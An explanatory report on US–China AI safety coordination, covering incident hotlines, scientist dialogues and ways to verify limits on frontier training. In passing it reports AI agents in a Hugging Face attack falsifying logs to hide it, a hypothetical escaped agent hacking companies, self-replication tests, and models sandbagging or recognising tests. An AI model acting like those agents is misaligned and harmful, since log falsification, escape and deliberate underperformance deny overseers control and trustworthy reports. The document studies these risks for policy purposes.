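Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel should be much more useful for accidents than for attacks, because a government whose lab caused an accident usually wants the other side to believe it was unintended, while a government behind an attack has a strong reason to lie about it.

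Someone also has to answer warnings, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff at an existing safety institute or a new regulator. Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, which would be essential if an incident affected nuclear command systems. But they are trade negotiators, and a warning about a runaway agent would need to reach someone available at any hour who can read the agent's logs.

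The duty to report is the part that involves labs most. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, since neither can pass on a warning it hasn't received. Existing rules suit this purpose poorly. California's frontier AI law gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the reports go to the state, not the federal government. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, but the agents falsified logs to hide it, so lawyers could have argued over whether it had to be reported.

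China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a fairly serious incident, and most other network operators have four. But the rules apply to cyber incidents in general, so they may not cover a model that behaves dangerously inside a lab without breaching anything.

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave the most detailed Chinese list of what remains to be settled. It wants the two sides to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if someone fails to report. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that they had left the specifics for November because time was very short in September. Neither government can do much to punish the other for failing to report,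 but each could fine its own labs.

Suppose an agent built by Alibaba escaped from a test and started breaking into American companies. Alibaba would tell its regulator, and the Chinese government would tell the US government that the attack was an accident and list the internet addresses the agent was using. US officials would then warn Amazon and Microsoft, which could block those addresses on their cloud services. The exchange might take an hour if everyone had practised, or several days if officials first had to find out whom to call.

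Alibaba might still delay because its report would reach American intelligence as well as its own government. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could make reporting easier by promising not to use a warning as evidence in a sanctions or distillation case, though neither has offered this.

Some people want the dialogue to go beyond emergencies. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, argues that the next topic should be what developers have to do before they release a system. If that worked, it would be more valuable than a hotline because it could prevent some accidents. It would also be harder to agree on, because the governments would have to discuss what their labs may do, a subject Trump has wanted to avoid.

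### What the scientists have done

Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. The participants can't commit their governments to anything, which frees them to discuss ideas that no official could yet propose.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum, are the best-known meetings between scientists from different countries on AI. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin brought the first group together in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or deceiving its developers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they called for national authorities that could respond to AI incidents and for agreements between countries to prepare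 for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to require evidence of safety from developers before deployment.

Labs have taken part in some track-two talks. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University, twice in Geneva in 2023. Those meetings were confidential, and a lab that attends such talks can learn how the other side thinks without having to announce a policy.

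Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has held talks with Brookings on AI and national security since 2019. The Safe AI Forum has held talks with Fudan University in Shanghai, but they don't seem to have led to any public decision by a lab or government.

It is hard to show that any of these meetings changed what a government did. The clearest direct result is the Brookings and Tsinghua group's joint glossary of AI terms, which matters because official negotiators are stuck partly on definitions. The group had also spent years discussing limits on military AI before Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. Those discussions may have helped, though the American government had already adopted the statement's principle for its own weapons in 2022 and was pressing other nuclear powers to do the same.

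The scientists' red lines have had some influence on research. In December 2024 a team at Fudan tested whether two open-weight models could copy themselves without help, and called self-replication a red line. A model from Meta succeeded in half of the trials and one from Alibaba in nine out of ten. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework also includes tests for self-replication and deception. Other people had worried about both dangers before the Beijing meeting, so the meeting isn't the only reason for this work.

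In the Venice statement, scientists had asked for something similar to the incident channel two years before Bessent proposed it. But he made his proposal two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which looks like a much more immediate cause. The scientists may have made the idea familiar enough for officials to pick up quickly. After the Washington summit, Yuyuan Tantian interviewed some of the main participants in track-two talks and found people more optimistic about cooperation than they had been a few months before.

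### The safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these are probably the best places for technical contact between countries. Their staff understand the tests and can talk to labs without having to sell anything. An international network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members have since run joint tests to find out why institutes get different results from the same model.

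China isn't a member. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It brings together existing organisations, so a foreign institute that wants a joint test may still have to work out which one to approach and whether that one speaks for the government.

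The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested Chinese open-weight models without their developers' help. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones and were easier to hijack. The findings may have been useful to customers, but a Chinese lab could reasonably see the institute as part of the competition. A joint test on a question that interests both sides, such as how to detect an agent trying to copy itself, would be a better start.

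### The United Nations and the rival groups

Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but the UN has no power over labs. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments set up the dialogue to exchange views, and its chairs write up the conclusions in a summary. The panel's reports can inform policy but may not prescribe it.

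On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on December 31, so his successor would have to get countries to agree to it. China wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States voted against the appointment of the scientific panel in February 2026, and Trump opposes international regulation of AI. A framework could pass the General Assembly without American support, but it would then have little effect on OpenAI or Google.

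Both countries are also building groups of their own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. At the Shanghai AI conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times. These countries mainly want access to the technology, which China can offer through its open-weight models. They have few frontier labs, so the partnerships do little to coordinate developers.

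The United States launched a group called Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel joined at the start, and Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed its San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. The declaration promises joint action against smuggling and theft, and also covers the security of ports, energy and computer networks. At the launch, the State Department said the group wasn't meant to isolate any one country. When asked about the declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

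Pax Silica could still help with safety among its members, which include several countries where American companies run data centres. For example, members could agree to warn each other if they found an escaped agent on their servers. But China is unlikely to accept rules the group writes without it, for the same reason Chinese advisers gave for rejecting American safety standards.

### Habits and empty channels

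Supporters of the talks don't claim the talks have solved much. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before an emergency forces them to. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make good relations depend less on the two presidents. Those contacts also include crisis communications between the two militaries.

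The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the best precedent for this view. During the Six-Day War in 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why American aircraft were suddenly heading towards the ship. A government whose AI had broken into a foreign network would need to give a similar explanation. The hotline worked partly because staff at both ends sent each other test messages every hour.

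The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. A line existed, but China chose not to use it when it was most needed. The single AI meeting in Geneva also shows how easily a dialogue can stop when neither side has to hold another meeting.

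The new dialogue could easily stop too, because it is part of the trade talks. The current trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and Beijing has threatened to retaliate against the latest chip controls. If the trade talks collapse, the people responsible for AI warnings will no longer be speaking to each other. Moving the channel to technical staff would partly protect it from a breakdown in the trade talks.

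Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He may be right about new limits on AI, but the missing parts of the channel are mostly administrative, and neither country would weaken its technological position by naming a duty officer or agreeing on a form. For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument, because ten weeks after the announcement the channel exists on paper but there is no known procedure for using it. A monthly drill would quickly show whether that had changed. In each drill, a lab in each country would report an invented incident, and the warning would have to reach a lab in the other country.

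## How could a lab's promise be checked across a border?

Outside evaluators can now see enough inside at least one American lab to have a fair chance of noticing a forbidden training run. Nobody has a tested way to do this between American and Chinese labs. Most of the tools needed for this are still designs, prototypes or short trials, and the labs don't agree on what a limit should measure.

Suppose Anthropic and Alibaba each promised not to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train any model. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a typical training run, so a run at the limit would occupy roughly 32,000 of them for three months. Evidence of a bigger run could turn up in either lab's records, data centres or chips, or in what its employees know.

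### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator would check the promise by reading the lab's records of which training jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing this. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that METR had started work at the company. Six METR employees now have the staff-like access that Anthropic promised in September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what the evaluators publish, but METR may publicly question those redactions. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

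Barring evaluators from seeing a model's architecture could make the limit on training harder to check. A common way to estimate the size of a training run is to multiply six by the number of parameters in use and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. An evaluator who couldn't see the parameter count would have to add up chip-hours instead, and the lab's logs might not include every chip.

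OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether the company's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Neither project is designed to measure how much computing power OpenAI uses for training.

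Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and choose which employees Apollo may speak to. But Apollo kept the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers can at least take them into account.

Evaluators also need time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

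Without evaluators, outsiders have to take a lab's word that it kept a promise. Anthropic says it delayed a training run by six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. METR could probably check the usage logs for compliance, but safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

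A rival would learn very little from a published yes or no. The evaluators learn much more, and Reuters reported that this is why Anthropic and OpenAI sought a lot of control over what evaluators could publish.

A Chinese lab almost certainly couldn't accept METR on the terms Anthropic accepts. The Chinese government would assume that an American evaluator at Alibaba might pass information to American intelligence, and Chinese secrecy law would apply to much of what the evaluator saw. The US government would have the same worry about a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic. It would be more realistic for each country to embed its own evaluators in its own labs, using a jointly written method, and for a small team from a third country such as Singapore to check a sample of their records. This would be a weaker check, because each government would be relying partly on people who answer to the other.

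### Accounting for computing power

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a lab keep records of its computing similar to financial accounts. The lab would log the chips, time, code and data used for every job, then sort the jobs into work that makes models more capable and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one illustration, capability research takes 64 percent of a lab's computing power and serving customers takes 19 percent.

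Accounts like these would show a rival how a lab divides its resources, which is commercially sensitive but doesn't explain how to build anything. Some labs may accept disclosing this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power, and says outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

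A dishonest lab could train on chips that don't appear in its accounts, or label capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if labs tried hard to cheat.

Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the promise. The method would easily show whether a lab had cut capability research from two thirds of its computing power to a fifth. But with that error, a lab with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could use 30,000 of them undetected, almost enough for a 10^26-operation training run in three months. So the method suits a promise to shift resources away from capability research better than a ban on any single run.

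### Counting chips

Counting chips depends less on a lab's honesty. Governments would keep a register of who holds AI chips and where, and check it against sales records, electricity use and satellite pictures. Chips are easier to track because many steps in making advanced ones involve only one to three companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with controlled nuclear goods, each of which has between six and 59 manufacturers.

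With cooling, 32,000 H100s draw about 45 megawatts. A separate building using that much power would be hard to hide, but the same chips could easily go unnoticed inside a much larger data centre that serves customers. Counting chips can therefore show whether Alibaba was able to break its promise, but not whether it did.

The register would also show a rival where the country's AI capacity is, which could help a saboteur. And Chinese companies would have to declare their smuggled chips, which they would have good reason not to do without an amnesty from the American government.

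No joint register of chips exists. Intelligence agencies can count some chips without anyone's permission, but they may not be able to show their evidence to a third country without revealing how they got it.

### Checks built into hardware

Hardware checks are meant to show what a lab's chips are doing. In the simplest version, which Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run can't answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work.

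That isn't enough for a data centre that is allowed to serve customers, because its chips are supposed to be busy. Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter check in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the lab would keep a full record of the run. An inspector could later repeat a small part of the training and see whether the result matched the fingerprint. The inspector would need to see some of the lab's code and data, so the test would probably have to run on a secure computer that both sides had examined.

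Mauricio Baker and colleagues found in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments could eventually verify compliance by combining security features in AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and checks that rely on people. But they noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Some simpler parts are further along. By December 2025, for example, Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in.

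Chips that transmit data about how they are used worry buyers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, which the company denied. Checks built into American chips also wouldn't cover Huawei's. Monitoring devices that both the United States and China could take apart and inspect look more promising, because neither country would have to trust chips designed by the other.

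### Reports from staff

A secret run of this size would probably need dozens of engineers, any of whom could report it. Inspectors could also interview researchers and keep track of most of them, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

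Reports from staff can expose tricks that no device was designed to detect. They can also be malicious, and an employee who goes to an inspector may reveal trade secrets that have nothing to do with the promise. The method will become less effective as AI does more of the work, because fewer people will need to know about each run.

In the United States, California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. But an Alibaba engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret training run could face prosecution. An agreement would have to require China to protect such engineers from prosecution, and the engineers would have to trust that protection.

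### What should the limit measure?

Training compute, the number of operations used in training, is the easiest measure to check. The chips and electricity it requires leave physical traces, and a lab knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts.

Evidence suggests that a limit of 10^26 operations would have restricted very little. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. A lower limit would cover more models, but it would have to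 keep falling as training methods improved.

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, so they are closer to what people worry about. However, a lab gets the score only after training the model, so any breach of the limit has already happened by then. The lab could also train the model to do badly on the test. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era.

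Pachocki proposes perplexity instead. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before later training turns it into an assistant. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/2 to the next token in a text and 1/8 to the one after it. Their product is 1/16. The square root, used because there are two tokens, is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Labs usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

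OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. An internal model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants labs to agree not to go below a set loss until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he hasn't suggested a first limit or a date.

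Comparing labs would be difficult. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the training data and on how a model splits text into tokens. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which it would be unlikely to share with Alibaba. A neutral body could write a secret test text, run it inside each lab and take away only the average loss per character. A rival could still infer from that figure how good the lab's pretraining was. The inspectors would also need to know that they had tested the lab's best model, so they would again face the problem of finding every training run.

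### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures in his December 4 reply and offered to work on shared measures. He doesn't think a limit should be based on loss, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code and solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

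| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), says loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

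He also thinks loss is easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a lab could adjust its training at almost no cost so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger models also do better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautions that the trend may be partly misleading, because models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

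Kaplan is right that loss can't be the only limit. Pachocki also listed the gap in reinforcement learning and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add a capability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These would describe the danger better but be harder to check in another country, because outsiders would need to work with an unreleased model and be sure that it was performing as well as it could.

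### What can rivals safely share?

American and Chinese experts would have to develop some of these methods together, or neither side would trust them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines the risks that such work could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival more than one's own side, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting flawed code.

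They judged verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable for coordination. A way to prove that a chip isn't training a model, for instance, doesn't make anyone's model better. They were more cautious about joint evaluations and shared infrastructure. A lab can use a good test of hacking ability to find where its model is weak, then train it on similar tasks.

This was an analysis of risks, not an experiment. Engineers who know exactly how a monitoring device detects cheating are best placed to defeat it. The two countries could reduce that risk by building devices that still work when everyone knows the design, as good encryption does.

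### The most detailed draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft combines most of these checks, but it is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, rather than control its pace.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a joint council and try to bring in every other country. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

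- **Above 10^24 operations:** nobody may train the model.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24:** the lab needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- **Below 10^22:** the lab needs no permission.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of those chips would need about 18 days for a training run of 10^22 operations and about five years for one of 10^24, so a small lab could do little forbidden training unnoticed. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, partly through surprise inspections and power records. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until hardware checks became good enough to replace some of it.

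The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. After a little over four years at that rate, a lab could use 10^24 operations to match a model that had taken 10^26, so the limit alone wouldn't be enough. Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

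The restrictions are severe. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but no lab could train another with that much computation. The draft would also give governments new powers to monitor researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than the draft would give governments. Their argument depends on how likely one thinks current methods are to produce superintelligence. Many who want pacing would not accept such a long halt.

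A country could also leave the agreement and start training immediately, since the draft lets it keep its chips. Scher and colleagues consider destroying the chips, which a country might need a decade to replace, but prefer to let people keep using existing AI. If sanctions fail, members could take stronger action to disrupt a forbidden project, though between nuclear powers that could be more dangerous than the broken promise.

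Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the full agreement, and they propose working up to it from confidence-building and transparency measures. Those early steps are the most useful part of the proposal for anyone who wants a milder limit, because almost any limit would need a register of chips.

### Can a pact work without trust?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments need to agree in advance on warning signs and on what each will do when one appears, but don't need to agree on how fast AI should advance. Wagman, who chaired a risk group at the international body that fights money laundering, suggests signs such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI, attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. Certain kinds of development would slow or stop if a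 sign showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up.

If the two sides agreed on a response beforehand, they would have less to argue about in a crisis, and neither would have to give up anything until a warning sign appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating risky enough that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

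The risk of being caught may not need to be very high to deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab got 5 by racing against a restrained rival, 4 if both held back and 2 if both raced. If the rival detects cheating with probability q and then races too, the expected payoff from cheating is 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q. This is less than the 4 from both holding back once q is above a third.

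That result assumes the rival finds out before the cheating side has gained much. If that takes a year, the cheating side may already have most of the 5. The plan also assumes that both sides will interpret the signs the same way and apply the brake even when doing so hurts them. Outsiders may be able to see a jump in computing power, but only someone inside the lab can tell how much of its research AI is doing, so Wagman's plan needs inspectors even though it could work without trust.

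### Preparing with China

The Institute for Progress recommends preparing verification tools before anyone decides to use them. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry jointly lead a consortium to build and test them. The consortium would set up hardware for experiments, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. Two government research agencies would fund longer-term work, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's help.

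IFP wants the American government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to verify that they are followed. Countries with national AI institutes would do similar work together. None of this would commit the United States to slowing down, so people who doubt the danger could support it more easily. It also fits Wagman's approach, since IFP's proposal would define in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky and move resources away from them only if a lab crossed a threshold.

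The verifiable data centre looks like the best place to start with China. Chinese engineers could try to hide a training run in it while American inspectors looked for the run, and then the two teams could swap roles. Neither country would have to open a real lab to the other's inspectors, and both would learn how often inspectors detect a hidden run, which no one has measured yet.

Another part of IFP's plan would make cooperation harder by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend America's lead. Beijing would then have less reason to tell Washington where its chips were, and Chinese labs would have more reason to switch to domestic chips, which American companies can't build checks into.
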